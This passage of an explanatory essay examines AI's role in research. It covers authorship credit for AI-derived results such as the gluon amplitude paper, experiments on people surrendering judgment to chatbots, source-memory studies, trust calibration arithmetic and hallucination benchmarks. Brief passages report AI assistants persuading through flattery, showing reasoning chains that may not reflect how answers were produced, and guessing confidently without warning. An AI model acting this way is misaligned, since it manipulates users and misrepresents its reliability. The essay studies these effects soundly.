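The scale is based on the assumption that autonomy, intellectual contribution and the opacity of the AI's reasoning increase together, but they don't always. AlphaFold is on the lowest level, although its users can't follow how it arrives at a structure. A model that finds the key idea of a proof contributes far more, yet people may be able to inspect every step of the proof.

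### The gluon paper

In February 2026 four physicists published a result whose central formula came from an AI. The result concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely each outcome of a collision is. Each gluon has a plus or minus helicity, roughly the direction of its spin relative to its motion. Physicists had often presumed that at tree level, the simplest level of approximation, the amplitude is zero if exactly one gluon has minus helicity.

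Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) show in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that the usual argument that these amplitudes are zero has a loophole. The argument depends on a mathematical choice that becomes impossible when the momenta line up in a particular way. This can happen in a theoretical spacetime with two time dimensions, or if the momenta are complex numbers.

The paper gives formulas for three to six gluons, and the one for six already has 32 terms. For the case in which one minus gluon decays into all the others, GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a formula for any number n:

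A = ½(s₂ + t₂) × ½(s₃ + t₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₁)

Here A is the amplitude without some standard factors, and each s and t is either +1 or −1. The sign sₘ depends on the momenta of gluons m and m + 1, while tₘ depends on the decaying gluon and the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. If the two signs in any bracket differ, that factor is zero, which makes the whole amplitude zero. Otherwise A is +1 or −1. The formula for six gluons has only four factors.

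An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the model ran for 12 hours, and that the physicists spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. The article calls ChatGPT a "powerful fifth collaborator".

The fifth name on the paper is "Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI". Weil is a vice president at the company. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, in *What does generative AI mean for science?*, write that he signed on behalf of ChatGPT, but both the paper and OpenAI's announcement name the company.

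The argument from contribution applies easily here. If one person had guessed the formula and another had proved it, both would certainly have been authors. But this is also an easy case for the conservative view. People who could follow the proof checked it and put their names to it, so they can answer for the formula even though they didn't find it.

OpenAI's place on the list is harder to justify. Unlike its models, the company can sign agreements and declare a conflict of interest. It has one, because it sells GPT-5.2 Pro. Caparelli Piochi compares an AI that makes a great discovery to a telescope, which can't win a prize although its builders may. That reasoning gives OpenAI some claim to credit, but it would also give the company a claim on every paper whose key idea came from a customer's conversation with ChatGPT, which few researchers would accept.

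The introduction states exactly which model did what. The section that presents the formula calls it a conjecture without attributing it, so someone who skipped the introduction would probably assume that the physicists had made it. A month later, the same five names appeared on *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026), a paper about gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. It acknowledges that both models "played a significant role at all stages", which suggests a larger role for the AI but doesn't tell readers which ideas came from it.

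### The AI Scientist

In March 2026 *Nature* published a description of the AI Scientist, a system by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic collaborators. It comes up with a research idea in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One manuscript scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

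People built the system, gave it the workshop's broad topic and chose which manuscripts to submit. But if contribution alone makes an author, the AI was the main author and perhaps the only one. The Uehiro post's requirement that some authors be human would then be hard to meet honestly.

On the conservative view, the manuscript had no author until someone took responsibility for it. The senior-author analogy doesn't help the team much, because choosing three manuscripts involves much less than guiding a study. To become authors, they would have to check the code and the results and be ready to defend the paper. Peer review can't do this for them, because the reviewers judged whether the manuscript was good enough but didn't agree to answer for it.

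Caparelli Piochi suggests a way to publish such work even if nobody can explain the AI's reasoning. The human authors would be responsible for designing and running a test of the result, being honest about the test's limits, and deciding to publish. This is reasonable when a good test exists. A team can rerun a machine-learning experiment with new data, but no comparable test exists for the judgement that two studies of school start times outweigh six others.

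In this respect the analyst in case C is closer to the AI Scientist's team than to the gluon physicists. The assistant did the research and drew the conclusion, and she chose to use it. If she lists the assistant as her co-author, her director will learn where the argument came from, but may also expect the assistant to answer for its share of the work. She would do better to write that the assistant found the studies and drew the conclusion, and to say which parts she has checked.

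## Overreliance: taking the AI's conclusion for one's own

The analyst can say in her memo what the assistant did only if she knows this herself. In experiments, people who work with AI often adopt its answers with little checking and feel more confident as a result. A week later, many can't say which ideas were their own.

### Offloading a task and surrendering judgment

Someone who uses a calculator to split a restaurant bill hands over the arithmetic, but she still decides what to add up and would notice if two coffees came to $400. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls this cognitive offloading and contrasts it with cognitive surrender, in which someone adopts an AI's answer as her own with minimal scrutiny.

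Overreliance depends less on how much work the machine does than on whether the person still judges the result. In case A, the analyst may still judge everything the assistant finds, even though the assistant does all the searching. Someone who asks a chatbot a single yes-or-no question can accept the answer without judging it at all.

Surrender also differs from overreliance, which means following a source more than its reliability on the question justifies. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with better results can be the best choice. Hardwig's patient stops judging his own heartbeat and is usually right to do so. An analyst might also overrely without surrendering, by thinking hard about a weak report and still trusting it too much. But someone who has stopped judging will find it hard to notice when a good source is wrong.

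### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation each time. Shaw and Nave registered their hypotheses in advance, and their three studies covered 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts.

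In the first study, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of about 25 points and a loss of about 15. They opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles. If the entire loss came from those puzzles, consulting the chatbot when it was wrong lowered accuracy by closer to 27 points.

People who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop below the unaided score is better evidence of its influence, since it reflects mistakes that people wouldn't have made alone.

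Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third study, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and their ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Participants were still more often right when they felt more confident.

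A 30-second limit in the second study lowered scores but didn't change the pattern. In the third study, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of the chatbot. But they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had to do a puzzle without it. The study combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which helped.

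Across all three studies, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they consulted. Shaw and Nave count all of these as surrender, which is a rough measure because someone may have read the chatbot's explanation, worked through it and made the same mistake. The experiments record people's answers but not how they came to accept them, which is also the difficulty in case D.

The puzzles take a minute or two, while a question like the one about school start times may depend on forty papers. The chatbot also made mistakes far more often than a current AI assistant would on such puzzles. The results therefore show how people behave when an AI is wrong, but not how often real users end up with false beliefs. By the first study's figures, a chatbot would raise people's average score if it was right more than about 36% of the time. Someone who accepts a right answer without checking it still benefits,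 though she hasn't grasped the reasons.

### Saying "I don't know"

According to Shaw, quoted by Wharton Executive Education (2026), AI advice is new because it "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely indicates that a subject is outside its area. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether having such a source changes people's willingness to answer at all.

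In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always answer "I don't know". The researchers chose details that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI answered "I don't know" 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask the AI. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

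Money helped a little. When participants gained or lost 10 cents per answer and saw a reminder before every question, those with AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%. People with the same stakes but no AI did so 41% of the time. The effect was about as large when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

Sensible delegation may still explain the results, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the bad advice rules it out. The participants didn't know the advice was bad, and someone who has often got good answers about films from a chatbot could reasonably expect another one. Newer models did correctly answer most of the questions they tried. The participants' confidence is harder to defend, since people who had never noticed the uniform were now fairly sure of its colour.

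### Learning that an assistant is wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss science, logic and probability questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Each person had five conversations of up to five minutes.

Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time, and the always-right one did no better, at 38%. People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and only evidence of errors reduced their reliance.

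The analyst gets almost no feedback of this kind. She would learn that her memo was wrong only if the district changed its timetable, waited two years and looked at the grades.

Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the persuasion strategy most closely associated with success. Flattery may therefore have helped to change the analyst's mind in case D.

### Visible reasoning

Many AI systems show users a "chain of thought", a text that sets out apparent steps towards the answer, or a summary of one. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this display can encourage people to give up their own judgment. It resembles human deliberation, so users may take it as evidence that the system understands the question, even though the steps may not match the process that produced the answer. If users also believe that AI is more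 objective or intelligent than they are, they seem to have a reason to defer to it.

Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but some experiments suggest the same. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants judged answers that came with flawed chains of reasoning. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the answer, and those who agreed and trusted more noticed fewer errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared different ways of presenting AI help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgment together did significantly worse than people without help. People who saw only its judgment also scored somewhat lower, but not significantly so.

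Lack and colleagues conclude that people should actively discourage asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. This goes too far for research. Whether the displayed steps caused the output matters for deciding how far to trust the system, but it matters much less for checking the argument, since a proof is valid however the model found it. Without the assistant's reasons, the analyst in case B would have nothing to check, and in case C she would have even less chance of understanding the conclusion. But she has to test the steps and not treat their presence as a sign that someone already has.

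### Professionals and contrary results

Most of this evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI when making decisions, and 20 of those studies used lay people or crowd workers. Shaw and Nave likewise tested visitors to a university laboratory and people recruited online. These participants may have cared less about a puzzle than an analyst cares about her memo.

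Expertise seems to help people resist wrong AI advice. Lack and colleagues cite experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, in which experienced primary care physicians did this better than lay people. But expertise doesn't fully protect anyone. In another study that Lack and colleagues cite, some participants saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts and said that the model must know something they didn't. Both studies concerned medical questions, and how readily trained analysts or scientists surrender their judgment to an AI research assistant remains largely untested.

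Some AI help does little harm even when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a method called Top-2 assistance on 122 questions. Compared with working alone, people were 17.4 points more accurate on questions the AI had answered correctly and 5.3 points more accurate on those it had answered wrongly, though the second gain could be due to chance. The paper treats the gap between these gains as a sign of overreliance, but good advice should help more than bad advice, and the bad advice here didn't leave people measurably worse off.

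### The AI memory gap

Even someone who judged every step carefully may later forget which steps were hers. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to propose solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. Each person produced forty ideas, each a few words long, and then wrote a sentence about each one. They had to use a chatbot's text for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so all four combinations occurred. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had produced each idea and each sentence alone or with AI.

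| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Named the idea's source correctly | Named the sentence's source correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report that the chance of correctly naming an idea's source was 92.4% for work done without AI and 37.7% when the AI had the idea and the person wrote it up. The odds, meaning the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, fell by 95%, from about 12 to about 0.6. When the person had the idea and the AI wrote it up, the odds fell by 86%.

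When people had taken an idea from the AI and written it up themselves, they usually claimed it as their own. Their score of 37.7% was worse than they would have got by tossing a coin. Their average confidence in these answers was 80 out of 100, and it was not significantly higher when they were right.

Source memory is the ability to remember where something came from. According to the theory that Zindulka and colleagues use, people mostly work out the source from what else they remember, such as the effort of thinking or the look of a page. These clues can conflict when a person and an AI both contribute to the work. Someone who wrote a sentence about flood-proof buildings remembers working on it, and that effort can make the idea feel like hers too. If the AI wrote the sentence, its polished style can make her own idea seem borrowed.

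The test may have added to the problem because it showed people the sentences and not the ideas. Anyone who decided that a sentence came from AI because it sounded like AI, and assumed the idea did too, would be right whenever both had the same source but wrong in every mixed case. The fairly high score for work done entirely with AI may partly reflect this kind of guessing.

Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people who have to rely on memory should do the whole sequence either alone or with AI. That would be poor advice for the analyst, because in case B she makes the assistant's argument more her own by checking and amending it. But mixing her work with the assistant's also makes the argument's origin hard to remember, and the better she reworks it, the more likely she may be to believe she thought of it.

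Source memory may be better or worse in real research than in this task. An analyst might remember one argument she worked on for a week better than forty short ideas from a single session. She can also look up her old chats, which the participants couldn't. The study had no group that worked with a human partner, so it doesn't show that AI is worse for source memory than a colleague. In earlier experiments, people also claimed one another's ideas after brainstorming together, much like Juhász's mathematicians, who "independently" rediscover an idea from a forgotten conversation.

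### Felt ownership

People seem to have a better sense of their contribution while the work is fresh. In Park, Arvi and colleagues' *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1. Before each new request, they rated their confidence that they could complete the task alone and their trust in the model to support them. On a seven-point scale, their confidence fell by an average of 0.115 points per turn, while their trust rose by 0.111.

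These averages are small, but 27.5% of the writers ended at least two points less confident than they began. Their essays shared more wording and content with the model's replies than those of writers whose confidence stayed stable. They also felt less authorship of their essays and less control over the writing. Their sense of authorship therefore fell along with their measured contribution, which counts against the idea that people who use AI simply take credit for whatever appears on the page.

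The two studies can both be right. Park and colleagues asked about a whole essay just after people had finished it, while Zindulka and colleagues asked about individual ideas a week later. A difference between groups doesn't show that any one writer judged her own share correctly. The measures of overlap left out material the writer had already given the model, but they couldn't detect an idea she had already thought of when the model suggested it.

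The study doesn't establish whether borrowing text lowered people's confidence or low confidence led them to borrow. Writers who lost confidence did ask the model to edit their work more often than the stable group did. Writers whose confidence dropped and then recovered were more likely to ask for feedback than those who didn't recover. Someone who asks for feedback still has to decide what to change, so she must do more of the reasoning herself.

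### Illusions of understanding

In 2024, before most of these experiments, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that AI could give scientists "illusions of understanding". *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) summarises their argument that researchers drawn to AI tools by the promise of productivity and objectivity may, because of human cognitive limits, believe they understand more of the world than they do. Their field may also fail to notice that its methods, topics and perspectives are becoming uniform.

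Shaw and Nave's findings on confidence fit the first part of this hypothesis, but being sure of an answer isn't the same as thinking one understands it. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, measured understanding more directly by comparing three ways for students to work with a language model. Students who used a standard chatbot reported high understanding but learned the least, while those who received guided hints learned the most. Because every group used AI, the study doesn't show that a standard chatbot is worse than studying without AI.

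The analyst in case C would find this kind of illusion hard to detect, because she has read a clear summary, nothing in it puzzled her, and she can repeat its main points. She may sincerely tell her director that she understands why later start times raise grades, and discover her mistake only when the director asks why a study of university students should apply to twelve-year-olds.

### Endorsement and disclosure as evidence

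When the analyst sincerely says "This is my conclusion," she endorses it, but she may not have weighed the evidence. People in these experiments felt confident in answers they had barely examined. The example of the student with the textbook proof shows that sincerity never guaranteed that someone had done the thinking, and AI makes it even weaker evidence.

An honest disclosure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people can misjudge which ideas were theirs. The analyst may claim the assistant's idea as her own. She may also credit the assistant with an idea she had herself, as participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study often did when the AI had written the sentence expressing it. If a journal asks months after the work which lemma a model helped with, a researcher may answer carefully and honestly but still be wrong.

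Zindulka and colleagues also discuss the "AI Ghostwriter Effect", which Draxler and colleagues identified: people may feel little ownership of a text that an AI wrote and still not publicly name the AI as its author. So when someone doesn't mention an AI, a reader can't tell whether they forgot its part or chose to leave it out.

Zindulka and colleagues recommend that writing tools record who contributed what, so that nobody has to depend on memory. Such a log would settle many questions about who wrote which words, but it would be less reliable about who thought of an idea, because it shows when the idea first appeared on the screen, not when someone first had it. If the analyst had already wondered whether tired pupils learn less, and the assistant then wrote the same thing, the idea would appear in the log as the assistant's. A dated note of her view, written before she asked the assistant,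 would show that she had already thought of it.

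## Calibrated trust: how much weight to give an AI and what to check

The analyst can also compare her dated note with the assistant's answer. If she wrote that start times don't affect grades and the assistant then reports that they do, she has to decide how much weight to give its answer.

### Trust and reliance

In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours, for example, could use his regular habits as a clock. If he slept in one day, they might be disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. A friend who had promised to wake them and overslept would have let them down. In "Trust as an Affective Attitude" (1996), Karen Jones described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, and an expectation that the person will be moved by the thought that you are counting on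 them.

If an assistant leaves out six studies, the analyst is disappointed much as she would be by a slow clock. She could feel betrayed by the company if it had hidden a known fault, because people there could have considered what she was counting on. So "calibrated trust" is a slightly misleading name for reliance that rises and falls only with how reliable the source is on the question at hand. A friendly or apologetic reply from the assistant therefore gives her no reason to rely on it more.

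### Relying too often and relying at the wrong times

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act accordingly. Someone can rely on an AI about as often as she should and still be bad at choosing which advice to follow.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Two analysts each accept 90 of its answers and reverse the other 10. The first reverses 8 wrong answers and 2 right ones, so she ends up with 96 right. The second picks her 10 at random. On average, she reverses 9 right answers and 1 wrong one, and ends up with 82 right. A third analyst who accepts everything gets 90.

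*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) names four ways people can respond to advice. Accepting advice is correct adherence if the advice is correct and detrimental adherence if it is incorrect. Rejecting advice is corrective overriding if the advice is incorrect and detrimental overriding if it is correct. The study measures appropriate reliance by whether the final decision is right. By that measure the third analyst does better than the second, though she never told a good answer from a bad one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* would describe her as merely complying with the system. Her method works until an update makes the assistant worse, which makes her decisions worse too.

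*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that accepting an AI's answer doesn't always mean relying on it, because the person may have already thought the same. Neither researchers nor the person herself can tell whether she relied on it without knowing what she thought beforehand.

### Should the AI's view replace the user's reasons?

Hardwig argued that laypeople should usually defer to experts. Linda Zagzebski makes a more specific claim in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), known as the preemption thesis. When someone is an authority for me on a question, her believing something gives me a reason to believe it that replaces my other reasons instead of adding to them. A patient who accepts this doesn't average his cardiologist's diagnosis with his own hunch. The main support for the thesis is the track-record argument. If the authority is right more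 often than I am, I will be more accurate if I adopt her view than if I compromise between hers and mine.

Benjamin Lange states the same thesis for AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI* and rejects it. He thinks the usual objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI:

- An authority may not have considered something the layperson knows, and an AI's good record can lead users to assume that it has.
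- People who have learned to trust a bad authority find it hard to question, and this is harder still when an AI also shapes what they see.
- A user who discards her own reasons may get none in return, if the system gives only a verdict.

The last objection fits a program that classifies skin lesions better than it fits a research assistant, which supplies plenty of reasons.

Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which the AI's output is one reason to weigh alongside the user's own. She still defers by default to a system that has proved more reliable than she is. She holds back when the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, when there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors, when a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it, or when she has reasons of her own that its output plausibly doesn't reflect.

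When none of these applies, Lange's user and Zagzebski's reach the same answer. The first applies to the analyst, because nobody has validated her assistant on weighing disputed policy studies. Lange expects few current systems to qualify for deference. Medical-imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come closest.

### A user who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 90%

Some arithmetic shows what each view gets right. Suppose the analyst answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and the assistant does so 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that when one is wrong, the other is no more likely to be wrong than usual. She writes down her answer before she sees the assistant's. Out of 100 questions, on average:

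- both are right on 63 (0.7 × 0.9);
- both are wrong on 3 (0.3 × 0.1);
- only the assistant is right on 27 (0.3 × 0.9);
- only the analyst is right on 7 (0.7 × 0.1).

They agree on 66 questions, and 63 of those answers (about 95%) are right. They disagree on 34, and the assistant is right on 27 of those (about 79%).

If she always takes the assistant's answer, she gets 90 right. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she is left with her own answers and gets 70. If she overrules it in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 80. So the track-record argument is correct about which answer she should give.

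But if the assistant's answer had replaced her reasons, she would be 90% confident every time. By keeping them, she can be 95% confident when they agree with the answer and 79% confident when they don't, so she also knows to focus her checking on the disagreements.

Her reasons can sometimes change the answer too. Suppose she is right 95% of the time on questions about her own district. When she and the assistant disagree on one of them, she is right about 68% of the time and should overrule it. In general, if their errors are independent, she should overrule the assistant only on questions where she is more reliable. A defender of preemption can accept this and say that the assistant was never an authority for her on those questions. I then find it hard to see much practical difference between the views.

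### When both make the same mistakes

Errors often aren't independent. The analyst and the assistant may rely on the same popular article, or journals may never have published the unfavourable studies. The next table keeps her accuracy at 70% and the assistant's at 90%, and changes only how many questions they both get wrong.

| Both wrong, out of 100 questions | Answer is right when they agree | Assistant is right when they disagree |
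| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (independent errors) | 95% | 79% |
| 6 | 92% | 86% |
| 10 (she shares all its errors) | 87.5% | 100% |

In every row, she still gets 90 answers right if she always defers and 70 if she always overrules. But agreement with the assistant isn't always a reason for her to be more confident. In the last row, an answer they agree on is less likely to be right than the assistant's answers are on average.

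Agreement is also worth little if she read the report before forming her own view, because her view may be partly copied from the assistant's.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found signs of shared errors in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. They compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with one in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person breaks any tie. They simulated the second arrangement by pairing answers that people had given without AI. The second arrangement was more accurate than the usual one in all ten datasets, and by 4.45 percentage points in the pooled data.

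The tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. If errors were independent, the tiebreakers should have done at least as well when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The arrangement still performed better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. However, it needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

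People in the usual arrangement gave the AI's advice too little weight overall. When it contradicted their own judgment, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was incorrect, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right occasions. This looks like the opposite of what Shaw and Nave found. People probably defend an answer they already have, and accept one much more readily when they don't. If so, the analyst is more at risk of overreliance in case C, and of stubbornness if she has already written her note.

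### When a check is worth the time

The analyst can't check everything. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an error she misses costs 3 hours to put right later. On average, a check saves her

error rate × 0.8 × 180 minutes.

If 5% of the assistant's claims are wrong, that is 7.2 minutes, so the check is worth doing. At 2% it is 2.9 minutes, and she would do better to skip it. The break-even point is an error rate of about 3.5%.

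The error rate at which a check becomes worthwhile depends heavily on the stakes. If a false claim could lead the district to rewrite its bus timetable for nothing, wasting 100 hours, the same check is worth doing at any error rate above about 0.1%. So she should first check the claims that would change the district's decision if they were false, and leave the background paragraph about teenagers' sleep until last.

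The 80% figure also leaves out a lot, because a check catches only certain kinds of error. If she opens the two studies the assistant relied on, she may find a misquotation, but she won't find the six studies it left out. To find those, she could search for studies that found no effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the report omits something that would reverse its conclusion, a 20-minute search finds it half the time, and withdrawing a memo takes ten hours. The search then saves 30 minutes on average, which is more than it takes, so it is worth doing even if every citation is accurate.

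Checking gets harder to keep up as errors become rarer. At a 5% error rate, she finds one error in every 25 checks, which takes about two hours. At 2%, she finds one in about 63, which takes more than five hours. After weeks of finding nothing, she may start to skim. If a skimmed check still takes 5 minutes but catches only half of the errors, it is no longer worth the time, even at a 5% error rate.

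Gutoreva and colleagues cite research in which people who relied too heavily on automated recommendations became worse at detecting errors. People also seem more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Sissi's baggage scanner adds fake weapons for this reason. The district could similarly give its analysts an occasional report with a planted mistake.

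A better assistant can lead to worse memos. If the assistant's error rate is 5%, an analyst who follows the rule checks every claim, and 1% are still wrong afterwards. If the error rate falls to 2%, she stops checking, and all of the errors stay in the memo. She saves time, but her director receives twice as many false claims.

### What the guessing rates measure

She needs an error rate to use the rule. The best-known published figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and they are easy to misread.

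According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partial and not-attempted answers. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer.

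In late October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were set to maximum effort, and the Google models to high effort.

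The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and was wrong on 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the published scores imply that about 65% of its answers were correct and 17% were wrong, more than three times Carbon's share of wrong answers. Excluding partial answers and abstentions, about one in five of Claude's answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's.

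Even these figures aren't error rates for an AI research assistant. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes it as a test of what a model recalls without search tools. The firm has also removed questions that had become too easy. Finding the sample size in a paper is a different task from recall, and weighing that paper against another is a third. The figures are most relevant when an assistant states a fact without a source. If a model rarely guesses, the fact that it answered is some evidence that the answer is right, but that evidence is much weaker for GPT-6.2 Astra.

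Two rates with the same name may also measure different things. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within about three hours. That same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for the model on the older version of its benchmark, down from 92% for its predecessor. A user who had learned in August how much to trust OpenAI's best model had to relearn it in September. By November, the rate on the newer version of the benchmark had risen again.

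### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides attempts to reduce overreliance into two main groups. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, and others show them how reliable the AI is.

Answering first belongs to the first group. The comparison by Berger and colleagues suggests that answering first helps most if someone else then settles the disagreement. The analyst could ask a colleague whether later start times raise grades and show him the report only after he has answered.

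Another method is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can go on. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these on 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks. The AI showed its plan along with a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Doing both may not have helped, and may even have been harmful. Participants found the question about changing a step more helpful than looking for assumptions, so users' preferences are a poor guide to what works.

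This remedy would suit the analyst, because some AI research assistants already show her a plan. If she asks what the plan assumes, she might find that the assistant is about to treat "grades" as test scores, which would be much harder to notice in the finished report.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and others, in which having to consider why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance more than the AI's explanations did, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating. The AI can raise the objections instead. In 2024 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues had a language model play devil's advocate in groups that were deciding whether to follow an AI's recommendation, and found some evidence that this helped the groups rely on the AI more appropriately. The analyst could ask her assistant for the best case against its conclusion. But if it never found the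 six unfavourable studies, it won't mention them in its objections unless it searches again.

*First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which displaying a model's confidence score helped people calibrate their trust. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people are less likely to accept a wrong answer that begins with words like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the phrasing. These signals are useful only if the model reports lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. A model that guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer often fails to warn the user when a warning is needed.

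Some researchers test how well people do without an AI after using one. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people practised fractions with an AI assistant and then took a test without it. The paper reports that feedback on their own thinking made them hand over less of the work. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI corrected people's false beliefs but gave them no lasting skill at spotting new false headlines without it.

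### Rational deference without the reasons

The same can happen to an analyst who does everything right. Suppose researchers eventually test her assistant on policy questions with known answers, and it is right 90% of the time, while she is right only 70% of the time. She writes down her own view first and finds that the assistant disagrees. She then checks the claims that matter most and looks for omitted studies, but finds none. It would be unreasonable for her to keep her own view, so she adopts the assistant's.

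If her director asks why she believes that later start times raise grades, she can give a good answer by describing the assistant's record and her checks. But unless she has also worked through the argument, she doesn't understand the reasons for the conclusion.
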